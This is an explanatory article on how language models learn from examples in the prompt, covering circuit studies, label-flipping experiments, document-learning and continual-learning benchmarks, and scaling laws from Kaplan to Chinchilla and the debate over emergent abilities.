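Linear attention is attention without the softmax, so each match score directly multiplies the corresponding value. If the inputs are the keys, the labels are the values and (1, 1) is the query, then the query's match scores with (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both 1. The output is 1 × 2 + 1 × 3, which is also 5.

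The two predictions agree because, after one gradient step from zero, the linear model's prediction is always Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x), the same sum that linear attention computes. Both can be wrong. If the examples are (1, 0) with label 2 and (1, 1) with label 5, the weights (2, 3) still fit perfectly, but one step of size 1 predicts 12 for (1, 1), and so does linear attention. Reaching 5 requires more, smaller steps or a correction for the overlap between the inputs.

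Transformers can learn to do both. Ott summarises three studies from 2023 that trained transformers on problems of this type. Akyürek and colleagues found that the outputs closely matched those of gradient descent and of ridge regression, another standard method. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the models performed approximate gradient descent and some more advanced procedures. Ahn and colleagues proved that the best single-layer linear transformer performs one gradient step with a learned correction for the statistics of the inputs, and that more layers can perform more steps.

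This is weaker evidence about full-size language models. The networks in these studies trained on numerical regression problems, not text. Much of the mathematics also relies on linear attention, while ordinary language models use softmax attention, which in the first example above would give each label a weight of one half and output 2.5. Other parts of a large network could make up for that difference. But proving that a transformer can carry out an algorithm doesn't show that pretraining on text produces it. A model whose outputs match those of gradient descent may also be using another method, since solving the first example exactly gives 5 too.

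### Task vectors

In the fourth account, a model condenses the examples into an internal state that represents the task. Two groups reported such states in language models in 2023. Hendel and colleagues called them task vectors. Todd and colleagues built theirs from the outputs of a small number of attention heads and called them function vectors. In the basic test, researchers run a model on a prompt with examples, such as pairs of opposites, and save a vector from the middle of the computation. They then insert that vector while the model processes a different prompt with no examples. If the model gives the opposite of a new word, the vector must have represented at least part of the task.

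Those experiments showed that the vectors worked but not how a network builds and uses them. Gibson and colleagues traced a complete circuit in their two-layer transformers. The first attention layer pairs each symbol with the one before it. A feedforward block turns each pair into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence to produce the task vector. A final feedforward block combines the task vector with the current symbol to predict the next symbol.

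When Gibson and colleagues replaced the task vector from a sequence of chain A with one from chain B, the network continued A's sequence using B's probabilities. The vectors appeared to hold the probability, given the sequence so far, of each chain used in training, rather than counts of which symbols had followed which. These probabilities are the p(task | prompt) of the Bayesian account. The network then used the vector to retrieve a table of probabilities that it had memorised.

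The same design could also develop an induction head, which estimates the probabilities from the sequence alone, without using the stored chains. Which circuit a network developed depended on how many different chains it was trained on. The task-vector circuit needs a shorter sequence to predict well if the chain was in its training data. An induction head also works on new chains. The task-vector circuit can too, but only if the vector is large enough, the later feedforward block is powerful enough and the training is varied enough.

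### A circuit in working language models

Gibson's networks never processed sentences, but Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Each prompt contained up to twelve sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", followed by a new sentence to label. The shop's task is nearly the same, so its prompt can illustrate the circuit.

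In the middle layers, about twenty heads add information about each message to the label that follows it. At the first "blue", they add that the message was about a late delivery, so the vector there holds both the label and the kind of message. At the final arrow, other heads identify the new message as being about broken goods. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare this with the information at each label and copy the label that matches, "green". Gao and Gao describe these upper-layer heads as induction heads that match on a class of sentence instead of an exact token.

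To test this, they made pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect and moved internal values from one run to the other. They measured the effect on the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 means the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one. Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class, while keeping its label, shifted the margin by 2.87. Moving only the keys at the label positions in the upper layers reproduced 2.35 of that shift. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08. The model had evidently recorded the sentence's class and little else that mattered for the answer.

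Copying is spread across many heads. Disabling twenty of the copying heads in Qwen lowered the margin by 0.74, but disabling any one of them lowered it by no more than 0.09. Disabling twenty random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. About two dozen other heads suppressed whichever label had appeared most recently. Disabling these nearly tripled the margin, but the model then tended to repeat the last label in the prompt.

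Copying also depends on whether any label has appeared more than once. With one example per class, Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time, compared with 96% with six per class. Without a repeated label, the copying heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and retrieved little. A label that appears once can still work if another label repeats, as "blue" does in the shop's prompt. This dependence on repetition probably stops the model from treating every arrow in ordinary text as a labelling exercise. The dependence was much weaker in Llama, which gave a label in 67% of prompts with no repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.

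Like MYCIN's inference engine, the circuit does not depend on the subject. The same groups of heads handled animals and food, English and Spanish, and good and bad experiences. But MYCIN's engineers had to write hundreds of rules before the engine was useful, while a language model needs only a few examples because it can already tell the classes apart. The circuit failed when the model couldn't do this. For example, the models never learned to label words by their third letter, however many examples they had. When Gao and Gao inserted the missing class information by hand for features like this, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%.

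They found the same kinds of heads in models from one family, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They also followed two OLMo-2 models through training. The ability to copy a repeated label appeared first, and the ability to select a label by class appeared last. The model with 1 billion parameters never learned to select labels by class, and it never learned the task. This may be one reason why Brown and colleagues' larger models gained more from examples, at least for labelling.

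### Do the accounts compete?

The Bayesian account is compatible with all the others because it specifies what a good predictor should output but leaves open how a network computes it. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, the task-vector circuit came close to the best possible prediction for someone who knows all the training chains, and the induction head came close to the best possible for someone who knows only how the chains were generated. Both results fit Bayesian inference, with different starting assumptions.

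Induction heads and task vectors are competing mechanisms in those small networks, and some networks developed an induction head first and later replaced it with a task vector. In the larger models, the evidence from labelling tasks favours something closer to an induction head. Most of the information stays beside the labels until the copying heads retrieve it, whereas a task vector would summarise all the examples in one place. But the copying heads may not be the whole mechanism. In Qwen, moving the outputs of twenty of them from one prompt to another reproduced about 60% of the effect of changing the classes. The figure was about half in Llama and 100% in SmolLM3. Other tasks may rely more on task vectors, as the 2023 experiments with opposites suggest.

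The idea that models learn from a prompt by gradient descent has its best support in transformers trained on regression. The copying heads do something that looks similar, weighting each label by how well its example matches the new sentence, much as in the sum Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x). But a simple lookup has the same form, so the resemblance is not evidence that a language model runs a training algorithm internally.

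All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. Gao and Gao also left out written instructions and long answers, which make up most of what people now ask of language models. They found that the same heads still retrieved labels after instruction tuning, so the circuit is not limited to models that have only been pretrained. However, the circuit does not explain how a model follows a request that comes without examples.

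## How far does learning from the prompt go, and where does it stop?

Examples in a prompt can help a model in two ways. If the shop labelled its messages "complaint" and "praise", the model would already be able to tell them apart from pretraining, and the examples would only show which task the shop wanted. With "blue" for late deliveries and "green" for broken goods, the model has to learn the rule from the examples. *The In-Context-Learning Puzzle*, a blog post about this research, calls the first task recognition and the second task learning. A model limited to task recognition could do only what it had learned in training, though that might be a great deal, while a model capable of task learning could also do tasks its training text never covered.

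### Random and flipped labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether language models use the pairing between examples and labels in a prompt. They used six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on tasks such as judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. They tested the four smaller models on 26 data sets and the two largest on six of those. They compared prompts with 16 correctly labelled examples, prompts with the same examples but random labels, and prompts with no examples. Correctly labelled examples usually raised scores a lot compared with no examples, but randomising the labels lowered scores by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In further tests on two of the models, even prompts in which every label was wrong gave better results than prompts with no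 examples.

Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The examples mainly helped the model recognize the task, by showing what sort of text to expect and which answers were allowed.

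Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, flipped the labels instead of randomising them. In six two-way tasks, they labelled every positive example negative and vice versa, but scored the answers against the original labels. A model that followed the prompt would score well below 50%. With 16 examples per class, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, and Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Small models changed their answers very little, and GPT-3 dropped to about the level of guessing but no further.

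The two studies tested different models and used different labels, which can explain why their results look contradictory. The largest model Min and colleagues tested was GPT-3, and Jerry Wei and colleagues group all versions of GPT-3 with the small models because none followed the flipped labels. Sixteen flipped labels all support the same unusual rule, but if 16 labels for a two-way task are random, about eight will be right and the examples won't support any particular rule. It then makes sense for even a model that can learn from examples to fall back on what the words mean. The difference in models probably matters more, because the models Min and colleagues tested also made little use of labels that were consistently wrong.

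Jerry Wei and colleagues also tried labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". On deciding whether one sentence followed from another, PaLM scored about at chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters but well above chance with 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score with meaningless labels by 9.6 points. It also made the PaLM models worse at following flipped labels, so a model trained to follow instructions may learn new labels more easily but have more trouble using a familiar word with a new meaning.

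The model size needed for task learning has fallen. *The In-Context-Learning Puzzle* reports a claim that only models with at least 66 billion parameters can do it. But in 2026, Gao and Gao studied models with 3 to 4 billion parameters that learned arbitrary labels from a dozen examples.

### How varied does training have to be?

It is hard to be sure that a task is new to a language model, because its training text is too large to check. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) avoided this difficulty by training small transformers only on number problems. Each task was a set of eight hidden weights that produced an answer for each input, with some random noise added. A prompt contained up to 16 inputs with their answers, and the network had to predict each answer from the examples before it.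 The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training while keeping the total amount of training the same.

They compared the network with two ideal predictors. One knows only the training tasks and predicts with a weighted average of them. The weight on each task is proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the sum of that task's squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. The other is ridge regression, which can arrive at weights that never came up in training. With only one hidden weight w, its estimate is

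w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose the training tasks were multiplying by 2 and by 3, and the new task is multiplying by 5. After one example, in which 1 becomes 5, the squared errors of the two known tasks are 9 and 4. The first predictor puts over 99.99% of its weight on multiplying by 3, and more examples can't raise its estimate of the multiplier above 3. Ridge regression estimates a multiplier of 5/1.25, or 4, after one example and 20/4.25, or about 4.7, after four such examples.

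With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues put the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training on the same tasks made the network rely more on the tasks it had memorised, while above it, more training made the network better at new ones. Above the threshold, the network could solve tasks that were not in its training, though it did slightly worse on its training tasks than it could have done by memorising them. This is a problem for the simplest version of the Bayesian account, in which a model only chooses among tasks from its training.

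Raventós and colleagues call these tasks "fundamentally new", which seems too strong. Every new task was another set of eight weights for the same kind of problem, so the experiment doesn't show that a network trained on multiplication could learn to sort a list. The threshold was only about 2,900 tasks for a smaller network, and a stronger penalty on large network weights during training also lowered it. Nobody has counted the tasks in a language model's training text, so we can't apply these numbers to language models. The experiment does make it plausible that varied training leads a network to learn new tasks from the prompt instead of only recognizing ones it was trained on.

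### Many examples, and a grammar book

GPT-3's prompts had room for about 100 examples. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind used that space to put hundreds or thousands of examples in one prompt. Performance improved on a wide range of tasks, in some cases to about the level of fine-tuning. Given enough examples with flipped sentiment labels, the model did nearly as well as with normal ones. But on some reasoning tasks, long lists of problems without solutions also helped. Those prompts can't have taught the model how to solve the problems, so some of the benefit of very long prompts comes from the model recognizing a task it already knows.

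The best-known case of learning from a prompt involves Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues gave models material from a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and some 400 translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters it shared with a correct one. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its prompt, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the human learner.

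Later in 2024, Aycock and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the Kalamang grammar book's explanations or from its example sentences and their translations. Almost all of it came from the examples. An ordinary translation model did about as well after fine-tuning on the same sentences. Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical. Kalamang therefore remains a strong case of task learning, since the model had almost no prior exposure to the language, but it is weak evidence that a model can read an explanation and then apply it. Much professional work depends on that ability, because new employees usually get a manual rather than many solved cases.

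### When the examples are misleading

A few examples often fit more than one rule. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested which rule models follow when they turn statements into questions. One example was "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn", which becomes a question if "have" moves to the front. A model could learn to move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct, or to move the first auxiliary it comes to. Eight examples like this fit both rules, but the rules give different results on test sentences such as "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks". The correct question starts with "Haven't", while moving the first auxiliary produces "Have my zebras that admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks?"

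Most of the models, which included GPT-4, PaLM and Meta's Llama 2, did well on new sentences of the same type as the examples. Their results on the changed sentences varied widely, and size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama, a 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, clearly beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at forming questions. Prompts that spelled out the reasoning step by step tended to raise accuracy on the familiar type of sentence without helping on the changed type. These models are now old, but a user who checks a prompt only on cases like the examples still won't notice if the model has learned the wrong rule.

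### Learning new rules from documents

The most direct recent test of learning from explanations is *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Tencent and Fudan University published in February. It contains 500 sets of documents with material that is unlikely to have appeared in models' training data. Experts invented some of this material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and altered or collected the rest. They also wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on the documents. When the researchers tested a model without the documents, it solved under 1% of the tasks.

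Given the documents, ten leading models of 2025 solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 23.7%, while its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 18.1%. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score by 2.5 points. The models did better when the documents stated the rules outright. All of them solved more than 29% of the tasks on applying laws and regulations, but the average was 11.8% when they had to work out a pattern from data or reason about a simulated environment.

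In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out the request for airspace clearance, which the manual required, and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. Dou and colleagues found that every model often ignored relevant parts of the documents or misapplied them. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* that a model can represent a rule from the prompt internally without that rule reliably controlling its answer.

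The scoring makes the results look worse than they are. Each CL-bench task has 16.6 yes-or-no requirements on average, and a model has to meet all of them to pass. If it had an independent 92% chance of meeting each one, it would still pass only about a quarter of tasks. *ContextGuard* (2026) points out that a model can follow the main line of reasoning correctly and fail on a few scattered details. The requirements seem fair, since *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the specification items it examined back to the task or the supplied documents. The twelve existing methods it tried for improving performance on CL-bench gave only limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt. A model could therefore learn most of a manual and still score low, though the part it misses may be essential, such as the airspace clearance.

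Everyday material is at least as hard. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), ten models were given tasks based on things like messy group chats and fragmentary records of people's activities. The best model solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. Newer models may do considerably better on both benchmarks.

A model that can accept a million tokens may not use all of them well. Every model whose results Dou and colleagues broke down by length did worse as the input grew, and Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell by more than 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs. Longer documents may also contain more difficult material, so length may not account for the whole drop. The earlier *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, isolated the effect of position by changing where the document containing the answer appeared in the same prompt. Models did best when it was near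 the beginning or the end. GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse with the answer in the middle of a long prompt than with no documents at all.

### Does anything last?

However well a model learns a task from its prompt, its weights stay the same, so it starts the next conversation from scratch. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones. People get better at a job over months and years, an ability researchers call continual learning, and critics regard its absence in language models as a basic limit on how far they can go.

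One reply is that lasting knowledge doesn't have to be in the weights. The system could keep its whole history in the prompt, write notes for itself, or store records and retrieve the relevant ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from Tencent's, compares these methods on six series of related problems, in areas such as fixing software and forecasting sales. In one series, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. A system that remembers what the columns mean should need fewer queries over time, but the database changes halfway through, which makes some of that knowledge out of date.

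To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its accumulated experience:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, the gain is 15/60, or 25%. The table gives the gains from the original paper and from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page. Some values differ between the two.

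| What the system keeps | Model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Full history in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| History, condensed as it grows (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Stored memories, retrieved when relevant (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
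| Its own written notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Its own written notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

All of these systems learned something, but even the best captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. That holds for the playbook and Sonnet's notes but is doubtful for retrieval, because Mem0 and the full history were practically level in the paper and Mem0 is ahead on the leaderboard. The best system quickly learned to predict sales but gained little at poker, fixing software or estimating survival in medical studies. A common failure was to reach a wrong conclusion early and stick to it despite feedback. Each series contained 12 to 120 problems, far fewer than an employee would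 deal with in a year, and the leaderboard has no model newer than April 2026.

Longer runs give memory methods more of a chance. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, let models work on 134 practical tasks for twelve hours each, learning from the results of their own attempts. The average score after t hours closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling and t_mid is the time needed to get halfway there. For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted ceiling is 55 on a scale of 100, t_mid is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93, which gives a score of about 30 after one hour and 51 after twelve. Experience clearly helped, though with diminishing returns. The ceilings are less certain for slow learners. The formula gives GLM 5.1 a ceiling of 63, the highest of the five models, but a score of only about 38 after twelve hours.

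*Context Language Models* (2026) used ten EdgeBench tasks to compare ways of handling a prompt that fills up. With the same 27-billion-parameter model, the ordinary setup stopped improving within two hours, while three methods that managed the prompt's contents kept improving for all twelve hours. Keeping everything in the prompt may be the best policy only until the prompt fills up.

Another reply is to retrain the model. Developers regularly release models trained on newer text, which puts new knowledge into the weights. This works well for public information, such as a new version of a programming language, but it is little help to the shop, whose labels will never be in anyone's pretraining data. The shop could fine-tune its own copy of a model, but training on new material can damage what a model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Asawa and colleagues did not test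 any method that updates the weights, so we can't tell from their results whether frequent small updates would work better than notes and long prompts.

Behrouz and colleagues at Google propose changing the design of the network. In their description, a transformer works at two extreme speeds, with attention responding to every new token and the feedforward blocks staying fixed once training ends. Nested Learning adds speeds in between. Some blocks update often, adapting quickly but soon forgetting, while others update rarely and retain knowledge longer. The network can then partly recover from a slower block what a faster one has lost. Their network, Hope, combines these blocks with a component that learns how to modify itself. They tested it on learning a new language, answering questions about unfamiliar text and finding information in long inputs. They describe the results as promising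 but present their designs as proofs of concept. A network that keeps changing its weights in use would have to avoid catastrophic forgetting for months, with millions of users, before it could replace the fixed models that companies now sell.

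## What does more compute and data buy?

The best-understood way to improve a language model is to make it larger and train it on more text. Since 2020, researchers have had formulas that predict how much this lowers the model's loss. It is harder to say how much a lower loss helps someone with a particular task.

### The first scaling laws

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported that error falls in a regular way as training data grows, in translation, speech recognition and image recognition. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues examined transformers in much more detail. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets ranged from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, drawn from an enlarged version of GPT-2's training data. They left the tables that represent the vocabulary and word positions out of their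 parameter counts because this gave a cleaner trend.

As long as neither the size of the model nor the amount of data held it back, the loss followed a power law. This means that multiplying the compute by some factor always multiplies the loss by a corresponding factor. The law is

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C is the training compute, spent as efficiently as possible, and C₀ is a constant. Since 10^−0.050 is about 0.89, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The table applies the formula with the constant that Kaplan and colleagues published. A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

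| Compute (petaflop-days) | Predicted loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |

Each row has ten times the compute of the one before and a slightly smaller drop in loss. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute. The trend held over many orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it ending, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

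They also found that the network's design had little effect on the loss. For example, a network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. A model's loss was higher on books or Wikipedia than on the kind of text it was trained on, but the gap stayed roughly constant as the model improved. Developers therefore didn't need a new design for each kind of writing.

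The compute for a training run is easy to estimate. To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its N parameters, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again. For D training tokens, the total is

C = 6ND

A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Their results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. The largest models of the next two years fit this advice. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had 175, 178 and 280 billion parameters, and all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

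### Gopher and Chinchilla

The advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. At every budget, an intermediate size gave the lowest loss. As the budget increased, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at about the same rate, so doubling the parameters called for doubling the tokens.

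Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and a model does best if the rate reaches its lowest point when the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so a loss measured partway through was higher than the model would have reached on a schedule made for that amount of text. Many of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

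The DeepMind team summarised their results in a second formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final training loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

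To test the advice, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data. The formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
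| Loss from limited data (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was so large that its size hardly limited its performance, but it was trained on too little text. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its predicted loss by 0.03 relative to Gopher's, while its additional data lowered it by 0.09. Chinchilla also used 17% more compute by this rough count, but that explains little of the difference. Training Gopher on another 50 billion tokens would have used as much compute as Chinchilla and lowered Gopher's predicted loss only to 1.98.

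The formula also gives the best split of compute between model size and data. If a developer moves a little compute from size to data, the loss from limited size rises at a rate proportional to α × A/N^α, and the loss from limited data falls at a rate proportional to β × B/D^β. At the best split, these two expressions are equal. For Gopher they are 0.018 and 0.070, so it clearly needed more data. For Chinchilla they are 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that even it was too large for its budget.

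Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's original data points from a published chart by reading each dot's position and converting its colour back into a loss. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind had used 20. Rounding the data exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused part of the problem, because it inflates the data term by about 13% at typical sizes. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the DeepMind study's lead authors confirmed.

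The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla's two rates are both about 0.028. DeepMind had therefore split its budget almost perfectly, even though one of its formulas implied otherwise. But the correction halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage and raises E, the minimum loss that scaling can approach.

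That floor limits how much a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss. If a developer multiplied both Chinchilla's parameters and its data by √10, the published formula predicts that the loss would fall from 1.94 to 1.86, and the corrected one predicts a fall from 1.97 to 1.92. This is a drop of about 3 or 4%, compared with 11% under Kaplan and colleagues' law, which has no floor and was fitted to smaller models whose loss was further above any floor. But the part of the loss that scaling can still remove falls by about 30%, so whether the return looks good or poor depends on the ability in question.

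Both formulas are empirical fits, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes another that combines features of both. On one collection of training runs, it cut the error in predicting the loss of larger models by about two thirds compared with Chinchilla's formula, though it did little better there on the most distant predictions. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is only meant to give the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers now often train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run once people start using them.

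### From loss to ability

Chinchilla's lower loss came with much better test results. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1%, compared with 54.4% for Gopher.

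The gains were uneven. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and on four BIG-bench tasks, including mathematical induction. Accuracy rose by only 3 points on predicting the last word of a passage, which is close to what the models are trained to do, but by more than 10 on a set of reading questions from school exams. No one could have predicted these particular results just from knowing that the loss had fallen by a few hundredths.

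One reason is that the loss is an average over every token. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on careful reasoning, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. The probability it assigns to the right token rises from 5% to 37%, which is a large improvement, but the average loss falls by only 0.002. That is less than a tenth of the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla under the corrected formula, and a slight improvement in predicting commas could lower the average by the same amount.

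Another reason is that more scale sometimes makes an unwanted behavior more common. TruthfulQA is a test whose questions invite common misconceptions, and Lin and colleagues reported in 2021 that larger models tended to do worse on it, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better. But the trend didn't last. Chinchilla answered 43.6% of the questions correctly without examples in the prompt, compared with 29.5% for Gopher. A downward trend across a few models can therefore be as unreliable as an upward one for predicting how the next model will perform.

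### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They listed dozens of examples. On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better. GPT-3 and Chinchilla failed to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, beat chance.

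If abilities really appear this way, scaling laws are of limited use for planning and even less use for safety, because a developer could predict the next model's loss to two decimal places and still not know what the model would be able to do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model has the same chance p of getting each token right, and only a perfect answer counts. The score is then p¹⁰:

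| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90.4% |

The first column rises steadily, while the last stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement with size became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-bench appeared under only two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the right option above all the others. They also used a strict enough score to make simple image networks appear to gain an ability suddenly.

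This explains many jumps well, and it weakens the idea that something mysterious happens inside a model at a certain size. Jason Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that the loss on some of these tasks improved while the scores were still at chance. But a harsh score is often the one that matters. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a program that crashes on its last line. Someone who pays for correct programs would see a real jump in the model's value, even if its error per token had fallen smoothly for years.

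The reply also doesn't rule out sudden changes inside a network. For example, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that induction heads form during a short period early in training. But that jump happens over the course of training a single model, so it isn't evidence that reaching a particular model size triggers one.

In principle, smoother scores should make abilities predictable, but a 2024 follow-up by Schaeffer and others found a difficulty with multiple-choice tests. The score depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one, and the ordinary loss measures only the right one. Suppose that, as a model grows, its probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 20%, while its probability for one wrong answer rises from 8% to 25%. The loss improves, but the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one.

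### Could loss fall without useful gains?

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection in nost (2021), *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, which breaks the case for scaling into four steps. First, loss will keep falling as compute and data grow. Second, it may fall to its lowest possible value. Third, a model that reached that value would need most human abilities, because predicting a textbook or an economists' debate perfectly requires understanding it. Fourth, these abilities will arrive fast enough along the way to matter.

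nostalgebraist accepts the first three steps and doubts the last. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, the scaling laws are important. If it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times, they are irrelevant. Most of the abilities people want might even lie in the last tiny sliver of loss above the floor, in differences too small to detect without far larger test sets.

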